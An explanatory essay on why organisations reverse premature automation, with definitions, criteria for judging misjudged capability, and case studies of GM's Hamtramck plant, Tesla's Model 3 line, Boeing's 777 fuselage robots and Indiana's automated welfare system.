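# What premature automation reversals reveal about deployers misjudging AI capabilities

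## What is a premature automation reversal, and what can it prove?

A premature automation reversal occurs when an organisation gives work to a machine or an AI system without adequate evidence that it can do the work, and later returns some of that work to people. Manufacturers have done this with robots, and other companies are now doing it with AI. The AI version had the nickname "AI boomerang" by October 2026, Bussewitz (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*.

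In its quarterly letter to shareholders in May 2018, for example, the electric-car maker Tesla admitted to "too much automation too quickly" on its Model 3 line (Tesla, 2018). It had returned a few parts of the process to manual or semi-automated work, a change it described as temporary. It kept the robots everywhere else and called them very successful.

We need some terms to discuss whether Tesla misjudged its robots or only its timetable. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts a system to work and decides what it may do. If a bank buys a chatbot, the bank is the deployer and the firm that built the chatbot is the developer. *Delegation* means giving a system a task, with or without a person checking the result. A *reversal* moves work from a system back to people or to a simpler machine. *Premature automation* means removing people or checks before there is adequate evidence that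 the system can do the work. A *capability misjudgment* is a gap between what the deployer believes a system can do in real use and what it does. *Recalibration* means changing that belief, and the delegation based on it, in response to results.

Premature automation and misjudgment often occur together, but they are separate faults. Whether automation is premature depends on the evidence at the time of the decision. A firm that dismisses its checkers based only on a sales demonstration has automated prematurely, even if the system turns out to work. If the firm had instead run a careful trial and still reached the wrong conclusion, it would have misjudged the system without automating prematurely. Deployers can also misjudge a system by underestimating it.

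Recalibration can also mean different things, such as automating more slowly or choosing different tasks to automate. In its May letter, Tesla attributed its mistake to moving too fast. A month later, its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company had tried to automate tasks that are easy for a person but hard for a robot, and would now automate the tasks people find hardest (Wieczner, 2018, *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla's Model 3 Production Delays*).

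### Four forms, one sequence

In a full return, people take back the whole task and the deployer switches the system off. In a partial return, as at Tesla, the deployer sorts the work and gives people only some of it. A deployer can also replace the system with a simpler machine, which Tesla did to a small extent by making some of the replacement steps semi-automated. In quiet rehiring, the deployer brings people back under other job titles without announcing it. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in February that half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire this way by 2027.

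Partial reversals are usually the most informative, because comparing the tasks a deployer keeps automated with those it gives back to people shows where it misjudged the AI. Quiet rehiring is the least informative, because when the job has a new title, records no longer link the post the company cut to the one it now advertises.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment as a decision from above to stop developing or using a harmful algorithm, usually after calls from below, and separates it from repair, which improves the algorithm and keeps it. A deployer that repairs a system and leaves it in charge has not made a reversal either. Reversal is narrower than abandonment because it excludes cases where the deployer drops the task along with the system. It is also wider because the system need not be harmful, as with Tesla's conveyors, which mostly harmed the company's own output.

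When misjudged capability causes a reversal, the deployer forms a belief about what the system can do, delegates work based on that belief, sees the results, and changes its mind. Any of these steps may fail. A board may delegate because a competitor has already done so, without any particular view of the system's capability. The results may go unmeasured. Managers may also blame the results on the staff, the supplier or the launch date, and keep their original belief.

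Research on individual operators gives some reason to expect beliefs to lag behind results. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, call the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do calibration. They call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Trust rises when automation performs well and falls when it fails, but it changes gradually, and after a period of poor performance it often stays low even once the machine works properly. Sometimes it also depends on irrelevant features, such as the colours and layout of the screen. This evidence is about individuals, whereas companies may also keep a delegation in place because of budgets, contracts and public promises. Still, it suggests that a deployer who has just retreated from one system may underrate the next.

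### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary for these errors comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would help. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that operators often commit both errors.

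Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, and many of those alarms to designers who ignored how rare the fault was. Suppose one item in a thousand is faulty, and a detector catches 99% of faulty items and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. In a million items, it will flag 990 faulty ones and 9,990 sound ones, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. Operators may learn to ignore such a detector even though its buyer was correctly told it was 99% accurate.

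Automation *abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate functions "without due regard for the consequences for human performance". The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse by operators.

Premature automation is best classed as abuse, because managers decide on it and operators have to deal with the results, but it doesn't fit the 1997 definition exactly. That definition concerns the people who remain at work, whereas premature automation concerns the evidence about what the machine can do. A fully capable machine can still leave its operator with an impossible job. The link between the two is Lee and Seppelt's point that automation fails because designers underestimate what the worker was doing, especially how often the worker dealt with the unexpected. A deployer that overestimates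 a system has often also underestimated the work it was meant to take over.

Some recent usage is looser. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts undesirable delegation to a system as overreliance, which would make premature automation a kind of misuse. The older division is more useful for studying reversals because it separates the employee who trusts a bad output from the manager who set up the work so that nobody would check it.

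### When misjudged capability is to blame

A return to people supports a verdict of misjudged capability when four things are on record:

1. A prior claim. Before the results came in, somebody with a say in the decision stated what the system could do.
2. A delegation that relied on the claim. The deployer removed people or checks, or built the process around the system. Boasting alone is not enough.
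3. A measured shortfall. The system did less than the claim, or did it worse, by some count and not just by general impression.
4. A change in who does the work. People or a simpler machine took over tasks that the system had been doing.

Tesla comes close to meeting all four. Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3* notes that less than a year before his admission, Musk had boasted that robots were giving Tesla an edge over older carmakers. Tesla built its line on that idea, and people later took over some of the steps. The evidence is weakest on whether the robots caused the shortfall. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*, gives output of 2,020 cars in a week against a target of 2,500, but that figure doesn't measure robot errors. Musk also blamed putting too much new technology into the car at once, which would slow down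 human workers too.

An executive's admission of a mistake is a good reason to look for the four items, but it isn't one of them. Executives make such admissions after the fact and to an audience, and they may find it easier to admit haste than a bad plan. If any of the four items is missing, the deployer may still have misjudged the system, but the cause is uncertain.

### Other reasons for going back

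Organisations may drop AI systems for many reasons other than poor performance. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed the literature on why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. They sorted about fifty factors into six groups: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development problems, organisational dynamics, scarce resources and the law. Insufficient model performance is one of these factors, and Chappidi and Singh stress that several usually act together.

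Researchers can also classify the same case differently. Chappidi and Singh place Klarna, a Swedish payments company that went back to recruiting human customer-service agents, under changing priorities. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) uses Klarna as its example of "quality-driven reversion", a rollback made because quality or reliability fell too low. Klarna is a case of misjudged capability only under the second classification.

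The simplest alternative explanation for a reversal is cost. A system can do the work and still cost more than the people it replaced. Ravindran and colleagues cite a Gartner forecast that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost. A call centre that went back to human agents for that reason would have misjudged the system's price rather than its capabilities. But cost and capability are harder to separate if someone has to reread everything a cheap system produces, because the wages for that work partly reflect the system's errors.

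A firm may also shut down an expensive automated line because orders have fallen, even if the line runs well. Gartner's Kathy Ross said that broader economic conditions, and not automation alone, influenced most recent workforce reductions. A firm that cuts workers in a slump and hires in the recovery may therefore seem to have changed its mind about AI when it was only responding to demand.

Customer preference is harder to separate from capability. Practitioners in Indian financial services told Ravindran and colleagues that fewer customers buy large loans and expensive insurance when an AI voice agent makes the call, though no audited figures exist. The agent may explain the loan flawlessly to customers who still want a human voice. Lower sales would then count as a shortfall only if the deployer had claimed beforehand that the agent could sell loans, not just explain them, which is another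 reason to insist on a prior claim.

Pressure from regulators, courts or unions can also lead to a reversal. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a proposal from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, scores jobs from 0 to 1 for the risk that later regulation will force a company to bring back human review. The score gives a weight of 0.4 to how consequential the decisions are, 0.4 to the demands of the jurisdiction and 0.2 to the cost of reintroducing oversight. A British loan-approval role in the paper's worked example scores about 0.85, above the cut-off of 0.70, so the protocol assigns a human supervisor. None of the three factors measures how accurate the system is. Union pressure can also bring people back regardless of the system's quality. But a union may also be the first to document that the system is failing, and Chappidi and Singh point out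 that stakeholder feedback often includes reports of poor performance.

AI may also never have taken over the work. An *AI-attributed job cut* is one that the employer says is due to AI, whether or not AI took over the work. Bussewitz notes that some companies cut jobs to free up money for building and deploying AI. Others may cite AI because it sounds modern. If such an employer later rehires, it reverses a job cut, but this doesn't show that it misjudged AI's capabilities, because it never delegated the work to AI.

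### What the known cases leave out

Even a case that meets every part of the test shows only how one deployer went wrong, not how often deployers do, because a failure becomes a reversal only if somebody notices it and the deployer acts. Outsiders then learn of the reversal only if somebody talks, and companies have reasons to keep it private. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a firm that makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that shareholders may have loved the original cuts, which leaves managers to retreat quietly.

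Public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news reports, have the same problem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise AI as the cause, a record has to survive, and somebody has to report it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and be judged to be within scope. If each filter let through 70% of the cases that reached it, only about 12% of harms would end up in the database (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

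The filters also favour sudden, dramatic failures that affect English-speaking consumers. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes and is eventually replaced without anyone naming the pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) likewise warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Chappidi and Singh's own data illustrate the effect. Among 2,109 entries in a public repository, they found 91 abandoned systems, 85% of them abandoned after deployment. The repository relies on public reports, which mostly concern systems already in use, so that percentage is weak evidence of how many organisations give up during testing.

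A rise in reported reversals would be just as hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw incident counts depend on the willingness to report, the amount of AI in use and the rate of harm per use. Reported reversals could therefore double just because deployment doubled.

When some cases go unreported, researchers can state a range instead of a single rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds, associated with the economist Charles Manski, that widen as the unreported share grows. In an invented set of 100 deployments, investigators know that 10 deployers overestimated their system and 60 did not, but know nothing about the other 30. The true rate of overestimation is then between 10% and 40%. Data on the other 30 would narrow that range, but closer study of the 10 would not. The most direct source of that data is the deployers'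 own audit records.

Some of the missing deployers overestimated a system and never found out, or found out and put up with it. Others underestimated a system and never gave it the work. Underestimation is harder to catch, because a deployer that never tries a system gets no results to learn from, while a system that runs badly produces mistakes that somebody can find. Journalists are also unlikely to write about work that people kept doing.

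## What went wrong when car and aircraft makers automated too much?

Factories are a good place to look for misjudged capability because manufacturers can compare each week's output with their plans. General Motors (GM) in the 1980s, Tesla in 2017 and 2018, and the aircraft maker Boeing from 2015 to 2019 all said in advance what their robots would do, built production around them, and later stopped using them for some of the work.

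### General Motors and the cost of labour

GM lost $763 million in 1980, only the second losing year in its history. Roger Smith, who became chairman and chief executive the next year, visited a Toyota factory and became convinced that GM had to automate to compete, according to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. In 1982, the company announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan. It expected 4,000 robots to run production there and cut GM's five-year production cycle by up to two years.

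Smith thought GM's main problem was what it paid its workers. According to *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a Tuck School of Business case study, he believed robots could "do anything" and told the car workers' union that every extra dollar in wages made a thousand more robots look practical.

Even perfect robots could have closed only part of the gap with Japan. Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, put direct labour (the people who work on the product itself) at only 10% of GM's total costs. That figure comes from a 2008 study, and by then GM bought most of its parts from outside, so the share was probably higher in Smith's day. If it was 20%, robots that cost nothing and replaced half of those workers would still have cut total costs by only a tenth.

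GM's automation was expensive, but estimates of the cost vary because they cover different things. GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion "on the automotive business" since 1980, which could include new car models and routine equipment replacement. Helper and Henderson give over $45 billion for acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985. The Tuck School's figures for new technology and automation are $6 billion in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985, a total of $25 billion. The highest figure in circulation, $90 billion, covers ten years, and Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* gives no breakdown of it. None of these totals is for robots alone. GM's most notorious automated factory, the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, cost $500 million, or about 1% of the $45 billion.

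GM's Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 driverless carts, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. GM had a small plant in Saginaw for testing new technology, with 42 workers over two shifts, but Hamtramck was a full-size car factory. Susumu Uchikawa, an adviser from Toyota, warned that GM was overloading it with untested automation and a new workforce at once.

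Many things then went wrong at once. The University of Texas at Austin's *Results* describes robots smashing car bodies and damaging one another, and guided vehicles that often failed. Computers sent wrong instructions, so parts went onto the wrong cars. Robots fitted Buick Riviera bumpers to Cadillac Sevilles because they couldn't tell the two models apart. The line sometimes stopped for hours while technicians debugged software. The monitoring equipment produced more data than workers had time to read, so they couldn't adjust the robots quickly enough. A year after opening, the plant was running at half its capacity.

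The best-known story about Hamtramck is less certain. The car industry analyst Maryann Keller wrote that the painting robots sprayed each other instead of the cars, and IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) repeats the account. An engineer who worked closely with the plant in the late 1980s later commented on Lean Blog that this might be an urban legend, and that some spray may just have landed on other robots. A blog comment is also weak evidence, but the output figure shows that the plant fell short whether or not the story is true.

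By 1985, GM's own reports showed that the Japanese cost advantage had not changed after four years of intensive spending. GM kept spending and planned to invest another $34.7 billion from 1986 to 1989. F. Alan Smith said that the company could have bought Toyota and Nissan for that amount, and that its capital spending seemed almost inversely related to its operating profit. The board approved Roger Smith's plans throughout.

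Findings from 1985 came too early to show much about a plant that had only just opened, because new factories take years to pay for themselves. But GM's plant productivity declined further between 1984 and 1991, when the new equipment should have been paying off, according to research by Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan cited by the Tuck School. Some of the investment may still have worked. GM's executives claimed that Buick City, a complex in Flint, Michigan, which they had improved for $400 million, was 30% more efficient than a conventional plant. They had also reorganised its deliveries of parts, however, so the gain can't all be attributed to the machines.

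Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at GM, Chrysler and Ford, had an explanation for the missing savings. GM's accounting treated every worker removed from the line as a reduction in cost. But an automated plant also needs *indirect labour*, such as technicians, supervisors and checkers, and Lutz said they cost much more than the hourly workers they replaced. The plants were also so expensive that GM could earn a return only by running them at full capacity. Lutz gave no figures, but Hamtramck fits his description, because at half capacity each car has to cover twice its planned share of the equipment cost.

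### How far behind was GM, and what did NUMMI do differently?

In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, Ford 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. Much of the nearly fivefold gap between GM and Toyota comes from who counts as an employee. GM made over two-thirds of the parts in its cars, so the workers who made those parts were on its payroll. If two companies each needed the labour of 60,000 people, including parts workers, to build a million cars a year, a company that employed all of them would make about 17 cars per employee. A company that employed 20,000 and bought the rest of the work from suppliers would make 50, without being more efficient.

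Hours of labour per car at similar assembly plants are a fairer measure. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports figures from a researcher named Krafcik, adjusted for car size, number of welds, optional equipment and other differences. GM's plant at Framingham, Massachusetts, took 30.8 hours per car, about 1.7 times the 18.0 hours at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. GM was still far behind, but by much less than a factor of five.

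Krafcik's comparison also includes New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture that GM half owned. Toyota ran production there, in a Fremont, California, factory that GM had closed in 1982. About 85% of the workers had worked at the factory under GM, when about 25% of the workforce was absent on a typical day and productivity was among the worst in the company. By 1986 NUMMI took 19.6 hours per car, close to Takaoka and better than any other GM plant.

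NUMMI did this with less automation than GM was used to, though its body shop still had 170 robots. Mark Hogan, the senior GM manager there, estimated that the plant was 10 to 20% less automated than a typical GM compact-car plant. He told Adler that Toyota perfected small automated cells and expanded them only gradually. This approach allows technicians to fix a failing cell while it is still small, whereas Hamtramck's technicians were debugging a whole factory.

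NUMMI had other advantages. It built a version of the Toyota Corolla, which was already in production and which Toyota had designed to be easy to assemble. Managers and union officials had tested every applicant for three days, and many of the workers had been unemployed and feared losing their jobs again. Even so, the plant's cars sold poorly, and it had not broken even by 1991. NUMMI shows that an American plant with American union workers could nearly match Toyota's productivity without heavy automation. It can't show how much of the improvement came from limiting the use of robots, because so much else was different.

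GM was slow to learn from NUMMI. Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised the company, recalled that a vice president had ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. The manager realised at once that photographs couldn't capture good relations between a union and its employer. Helper and Henderson argue that GM's leaders had accepted by then that Toyota was doing something different, but still looked for the difference in the equipment.

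Hamtramck itself recovered. Its manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that simply removing "all the unproved and misapplied technology" had improved production and efficiency. Between 1986 and 1991 the plant cut discrepancies per vehicle by 73% and raised productivity by 65%. But Tibbitts gave most of the credit to employee involvement. Assemblers who got an early look at the new Seville and Eldorado prompted almost 300 design changes. The Seville's bumper system went from 217 fasteners in the 1990 model to 34 in the 1992 model. It is therefore hard to tell how much removing the machines achieved, or how many of their tasks went to people rather than disappearing from the design.

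Hamtramck is therefore good evidence that GM misjudged what automation could do. GM's overall decline is much weaker evidence, because better robots would not have made its cars more attractive. The company's share of the American market fell from 48% to 36% while Smith was in charge, but Helper and Henderson attribute its long decline mainly to poor design, low quality and low productivity in nearly every part of the business, including its dealings with suppliers.

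### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla builds the Model 3 in the Fremont factory that NUMMI once occupied. In its shareholder letter for the fourth quarter of 2017, Tesla (2018) still aimed to make 5,000 of the cars a week by the end of June 2018. It had made 260 in the whole third quarter of 2017 and 2,425 in the fourth. In the last week of March 2018, it made only 2,020.

For months, the main bottleneck was the battery module line. A car factory can go only as fast as its slowest stage, so the success of the welding robots made little difference to output. The network of conveyors that moved parts was a second problem. Korosec reported that Musk told CBS the network was "crazy" and complex and did not work, and that Tesla had got rid of all of it.

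Tesla built a robot, which Musk called "flufferbot", that used a vision system to pick up fibreglass mats, place them on top of battery packs and bond them. In a call with investors, reported by Fortune (2018), Musk said the robot was incredibly difficult to make work because machines are bad at picking up pieces of fluff and human hands are much better at it. A mat bends and never lies quite the same way twice, so a task that is easy for a person is a hard vision and gripping problem for a robot. This is a clear example of misjudged capability because the robot failed at the task itself, not because of a shortage of parts or customers.

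Tesla returned work to people on parts of the battery module line, in part of the system for moving materials and in two steps of general assembly. General assembly, where workers and machines add components to a painted body, had fewer than 50 steps. Tesla kept the robots that installed seats, wheels and instrument panels, and said that they spared workers some awkward lifting and made the factory safer. It overcame most of the battery bottleneck by adding several semi-automated lines and improving the original ones. Tesla warned investors that the extra labour would reduce its profit margin for a while. It still had a new, fully automated module line on order from its engineers in Germany.

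General assembly was the next obstacle. The main line, called GA3, relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring components to the cars. The lifters broke down fairly often and stood close together, and Tesla (2018) admitted in its second-quarter letter that this had made it much harder than expected to speed up the line. With so many machines, even rare faults can often stop a line. If a line has 300 lifters that each work 99.9% of the time, and any one fault stops the line, each lifter would pass almost any test on its own. But if the faults are independent, the line will run only 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

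Tesla responded by building a second line, GA4, with a layout and processes like those it already used for its older models. It put up a tent outside the factory to house the line so that people could do more of the work by hand, according to Fortune (2019). Tesla made about 7,000 vehicles of all kinds in the last week of June, and roughly 5,000 Model 3s in each of several weeks in July.

According to Tesla, cars from GA4 cost about as much to make as cars from GA3 and were about as good. If so, the lifters were saving the company almost nothing at the time. Even if this automation, Tesla's most troublesome, had worked perfectly, it could not have saved much, because general assembly made up only about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, leaving out the components. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Tesla built GA4 after months of experience with the car, and it expected GA3 to reach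 5,000 cars a week soon as well.

Tesla soon became profitable. Tesla (2018) reported that it earned $312 million in the third quarter and made an average of about 4,300 Model 3s a week, excluding planned shutdowns. That was below the 5,000 it had made in its best weeks, but more than double the rate in March. Tesla also seems to have become more cautious about automating production of its solar roof tiles. In its second-quarter letter, the company said it wanted to simplify the production process before putting significant money into automating the factory.

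### Boeing's fuselage robots

In July 2014, Boeing (2014) announced that robots would fasten together the fuselage of the 777, its large twin-engine airliner. The system, called Fuselage Automated Upright Build (FAUB), would drill the holes and install some 60,000 fasteners that mechanics were then installing by hand. (Boeing's later figure is about 50,000.) More than half of all injuries on the 777 programme happened during this work, so Boeing had a good reason to automate it. The company also expected to build faster and get more of the work right first time.

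Dominic Gates of the Seattle Times visited the new building in 2016 and described the assembly process in *Boeing's struggle with 777 assembly robots adds to Everett production snarl*. Mechanics first set 14 large panels on a wheeled cradle, lined up holes that the suppliers had drilled in them, and tacked the panels together with temporary fasteners. The cradle then rolled to a cell with four robots, one pair for the upper half of the fuselage and one for the lower half. In each pair, the robot outside the skin drilled a hole and inserted a rivet, and the robot inside flattened the other end at the same moment. Mechanics put in the remaining fasteners by hand at two further stations.

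By then the goal was for the robots to do the hardest 20% of the fastening, much less than the 2014 announcement had suggested. Even so, Boeing struggled to keep the inside and outside robots moving together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line*. The two machines had to meet at the same point on opposite sides of a metal sheet thousands of times, which works only if the sheet is in the exact position set in the program.

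When Boeing started automating 777 production, the panels didn't fit together well, and getting them into position put production as much as two days behind schedule. Jason Clark, the vice president in charge, told HeraldNet that the old method had relied heavily on mechanics who adjusted as they went (*Boeing's automated 777 production system is back on track*, 2017). They hadn't drilled every rivet hole in exactly the same spot or loaded every panel in exactly the same position, but the finished aircraft had still met the standard. "Automation can't adjust" in that way, Clark said. On one sharply curved part of the skin, the robots inserted several hundred rivets before engineers saw that the work wasn't precise enough, and all of the rivets had to be removed. On another aircraft, somebody ran the robots after a software change without simulating it first, and they damaged a panel so badly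 that Boeing had to replace it.

Mechanics and managers disagreed about how much harm this did. Mechanics told Gates that fuselage sections were arriving with hundreds of unfinished jobs, and that they were working long overtime with two days off a month. One called the system "a horrible failure". Clark conceded that FAUB was much harder to set up than Boeing had expected and had added to the backlog, but blamed most of the disruption on suppliers, one of which had just been through a strike of nearly six weeks. The robots could hardly have caused all of the trouble on every aircraft, since they made only about one fuselage section in six. Boeing was using them for one section of every second aircraft, and each 777 fuselage has three sections.

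Clark was less convincing in January 2017, when the company said the system was back on track. Boeing's data showed a tenth as many repairs after accidents in the FAUB building as on the traditional line. If that was a simple count, it is weak evidence that the robots did better, because they were also building far fewer sections.

In mid-2019 Boeing gave up on the robots for the forward and aft sections and switched to "flex tracks", which it already used on the 787. These are flexible rails that mechanics attach to the outside of the fuselage, and a computer-controlled drill moves along them to make the holes. Drilling, which is among the most physically demanding parts of the job, stayed automated, but mechanics went back to putting in the fasteners by hand from inside the fuselage.

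Boeing wrote *777 Quality Information*, its account of the change, to express its full confidence in the aircraft's safety. It says there that it had fully implemented FAUB by the end of 2015, which is hard to reconcile with what its own executives told reporters. In 2016, Clark said the system had built only 20 fuselage sections so far, and in January 2017 the system was still making only every second forward section. The reports from the time are more reliable on the dates.

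Boeing's explanation for the change is politer than the mechanics', but both imply that the robots created work. Boeing says that flex tracks gave higher quality and needed less work by hand than the robots had. That seems odd, since people insert the fasteners when flex tracks are used, unless people had been spending a lot of time correcting the robots. The Seattle Times reported in November 2019 that finishing the robots' work often took longer than doing the whole job by hand would have, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Boeing Fires Its Fuselage-Assembling Robots, Goes Back To Using Humans* (2019). Industry sources also told Reuters about problems with reliability and rework, for *Boeing drops automation system used to build 777 jets* (2019).

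Boeing planned no change in total staffing when it dropped the robots, which makes sense if the mechanics had never left. The unchanged staffing means the robots had saved little labour.

Boeing kept the robots on the middle section of the fuselage, which are simpler and never had to synchronize with a second robot. The fasteners there come in two parts, so one robot works on the outside while a mechanic follows along inside and fits a collar on each fastener by hand. The flex tracks divide the work in the same way. Boeing's robots could evidently drill and insert fasteners well enough, but Boeing failed to get two robots to do one job reliably from opposite sides of parts that varied slightly.

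It is harder to say whether anybody could have made the robots work. Jessica Kinman of Dassault Systèmes, a company that advises manufacturers on digital factories, said that Airbus and others successfully use the same or a very similar system. Leeham News (2019), an aviation trade publication, found no clear explanation for why Boeing couldn't. One possible reason is the age of the aircraft, which Boeing has been building since the 1990s with methods that relied on skilled manual work. Clark said afterwards that the company had learned from the robots how to design for automation. Before the switch, Boeing had also replaced some rivets with easier fasteners, which may account for part of the improvement it credits to the flex tracks and might have helped the robots too.

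### What the three cases share, and where they differ

All three companies overlooked *hidden work*, the work people do that no job description or metric records. Boeing's mechanics nudged panels into place, and a worker at GM would have noticed that a bumper belonged to a different car. Nobody had listed these tasks, so the companies didn't ask whether a robot could do them. Trials can mislead for the same reason, since a robot can pass every test on the listed task and then fail at an unlisted one. Hidden work also matters in Ford's recent return to its veteran engineers.

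Most of the failures also came from how the machines were connected. A software fault at GM's Hamtramck plant stopped the line for hours, and at Tesla the problem was too many lifters. The automation that lasted was usually easier to separate from the rest, such as a drill on a rail, a robot that worked without a partner, or one of Toyota's small cells. This suggests that a deployer can misjudge a system even after judging each machine in it correctly. GM and Tesla both put many new machines to work together before they knew how the whole system would run.

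None of the companies went back to building by hand. Boeing and Tesla moved much of the work to simpler machines with people beside them, and kept using robots for most of what robots already did well. Their mistake was therefore automating too much, and it would be inaccurate to say that automation failed. The same is probably true of GM's Hamtramck plant, though there is less documentation of what GM removed there.

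The three companies differed most in how quickly they responded to bad results. Tesla had promised investors a weekly production figure, missed it in public, and changed its line within about nine months of building its first Model 3s. Boeing took around four years, during which its managers described the trouble as teething problems. GM had its own evidence of poor results by 1985 but still planned to spend billions more. Part of the explanation may be that Tesla's shortfall was a single figure that anyone could check, whereas GM's was a comparison with Japan in internal reports. The size of the error doesn't explain the difference, since GM had the most to lose.

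Hamtramck is the clearest case of premature automation as defined here, because GM combined untested machines with a new workforce in a new plant. Tesla comes close, because it made its first Model 3s on a line that already depended on the lifters and conveyors. Boeing, by contrast, tested its robots at a separate site, brought them in slowly and kept the old line running beside them. It still overestimated what the robots could do, which led to years of rework. But aircraft kept leaving the factory because Boeing had not yet removed the mechanics who could finish them.

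## What went wrong in services before generative AI?

Boeing's mechanics could see a bad rivet and remove it before the aircraft left the factory. Errors are harder to see when an organisation automates judgments about people's circumstances or about prices. A letter that wrongly refuses food stamps looks just like a correct refusal, and the recipient may not know which it is. Indiana's welfare system, Michigan's search for unemployment fraud and the home-buying business of the property website Zillow all produced errors of this kind between 2007 and 2021. None involved generative AI, and Indiana's software made few judgments of its own.

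### Indiana gives up its caseworkers

Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, called his state's welfare system the worst in America. *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp* (Indiana Court of Appeals, 2014) says analysts had found that clients were making more than two million unnecessary trips a year. The state wanted faster and more accurate decisions, less fraud and lower administrative costs, and in December 2006 it signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM for a system in which people would apply online or by phone.

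Most of the staff kept their jobs, but their work changed. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM, which had to offer them the same pay for at least two years, according to Government Technology's *Indiana Welfare Automation Project*. Previously, each caseworker had guided a set of families through the whole application. Now software put each task into a queue for the call centres, and applicants spoke to a different operator every time they called, according to Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023).

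Welfare applications need a lot of paperwork. Applicants had to prove their identity, income and expenses, and repeat much of this every six to twelve months. A caseworker who knew the family could notice a missing document and ask for it. Under the new system, a single missing document was enough for a denial, and the letter didn't specify which one. Wu and Meyer cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which reports that about 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007 and that nearly 283,000 had gone missing by early 2009. Some call-centre workers fell so far behind that they recommended denying applications just to make their work look punctual. The applicants then had to appeal or start again.

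Indiana copied its plan from Texas, which cancelled its own contract with the consulting firm Accenture in 2007, before Indiana began. Zach Main, a senior official at Indiana's agency, blamed Texas for replacing seasoned caseworkers with "$8-per-hour people off the street" and thought Indiana would avoid the problem by keeping its experienced staff. He doesn't seem to have considered that experienced staff would be less useful if they never dealt with the same family twice.

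The new system started in 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007. Problems with the call centre, late processing and incorrect procedures appeared immediately, according to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016). The state still approved expansion to 27 more counties in March 2008 and another 20 in May, for a total of 59 of 92. These counties had approved 85% of applications within 30 days before the change, but fewer than half afterwards, according to the federal agency that oversees food stamps. Mitchell Roob, who ran Indiana's agency, replied that glitches were typical at the start of large outsourcing projects.

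### How much worse did Indiana's decisions get?

Ernest Davis's 2018 SIAM News review of Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* gives a combined error rate that rose from 5.9% to 19.4% between 2006 and 2008, mostly because of wrongful denials. The 5.9% combines 4.4% for benefits wrongly awarded and 1.5% for benefits wrongly denied. Federal reviews measure wrongful awards among households that receive benefits, and wrongful denials among households that the state turned away or cut off. If Eubanks's rates work the same way, their sum isn't a percentage of any single group. Even so, if wrongful awards stayed at 4.4%, wrongful denials rose tenfold, to 15%.

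Indiana's payment error rate for food stamps changed little, from 6.64% in the 2006 fiscal year to 7.51% in 2008 and 7.13% in 2009, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2009* (2010). But this rate covers only payments to households already in the programme. The service counts wrongful denials separately, so an official who watched only payment errors would have seen little wrong. The rate also covers the whole state, while the new system handled only 48% of the state's caseload.

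Eubanks told WCLK (2018) that Indiana denied a million applications in the first three years, 54% more than in the three years before. Some of that increase would have happened even with a perfect system, because unemployment in the state more than doubled during the recession and many more people applied.

To separate the system's effect from the recession's, Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in the 59 counties with enrolment in counties that never got the new system, leaving out the two most populous. Food-stamp enrolment in the two groups had followed parallel trends for 18 years. A year after automation, enrolment in the 59 counties had fallen relative to the others by 15% for food stamps, 24% for cash welfare and 4% for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. This order fits the paperwork explanation, since each renewal was another chance for a document to go missing,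 and families on cash welfare had to renew every six months while Medicaid patients usually renewed only once a year.

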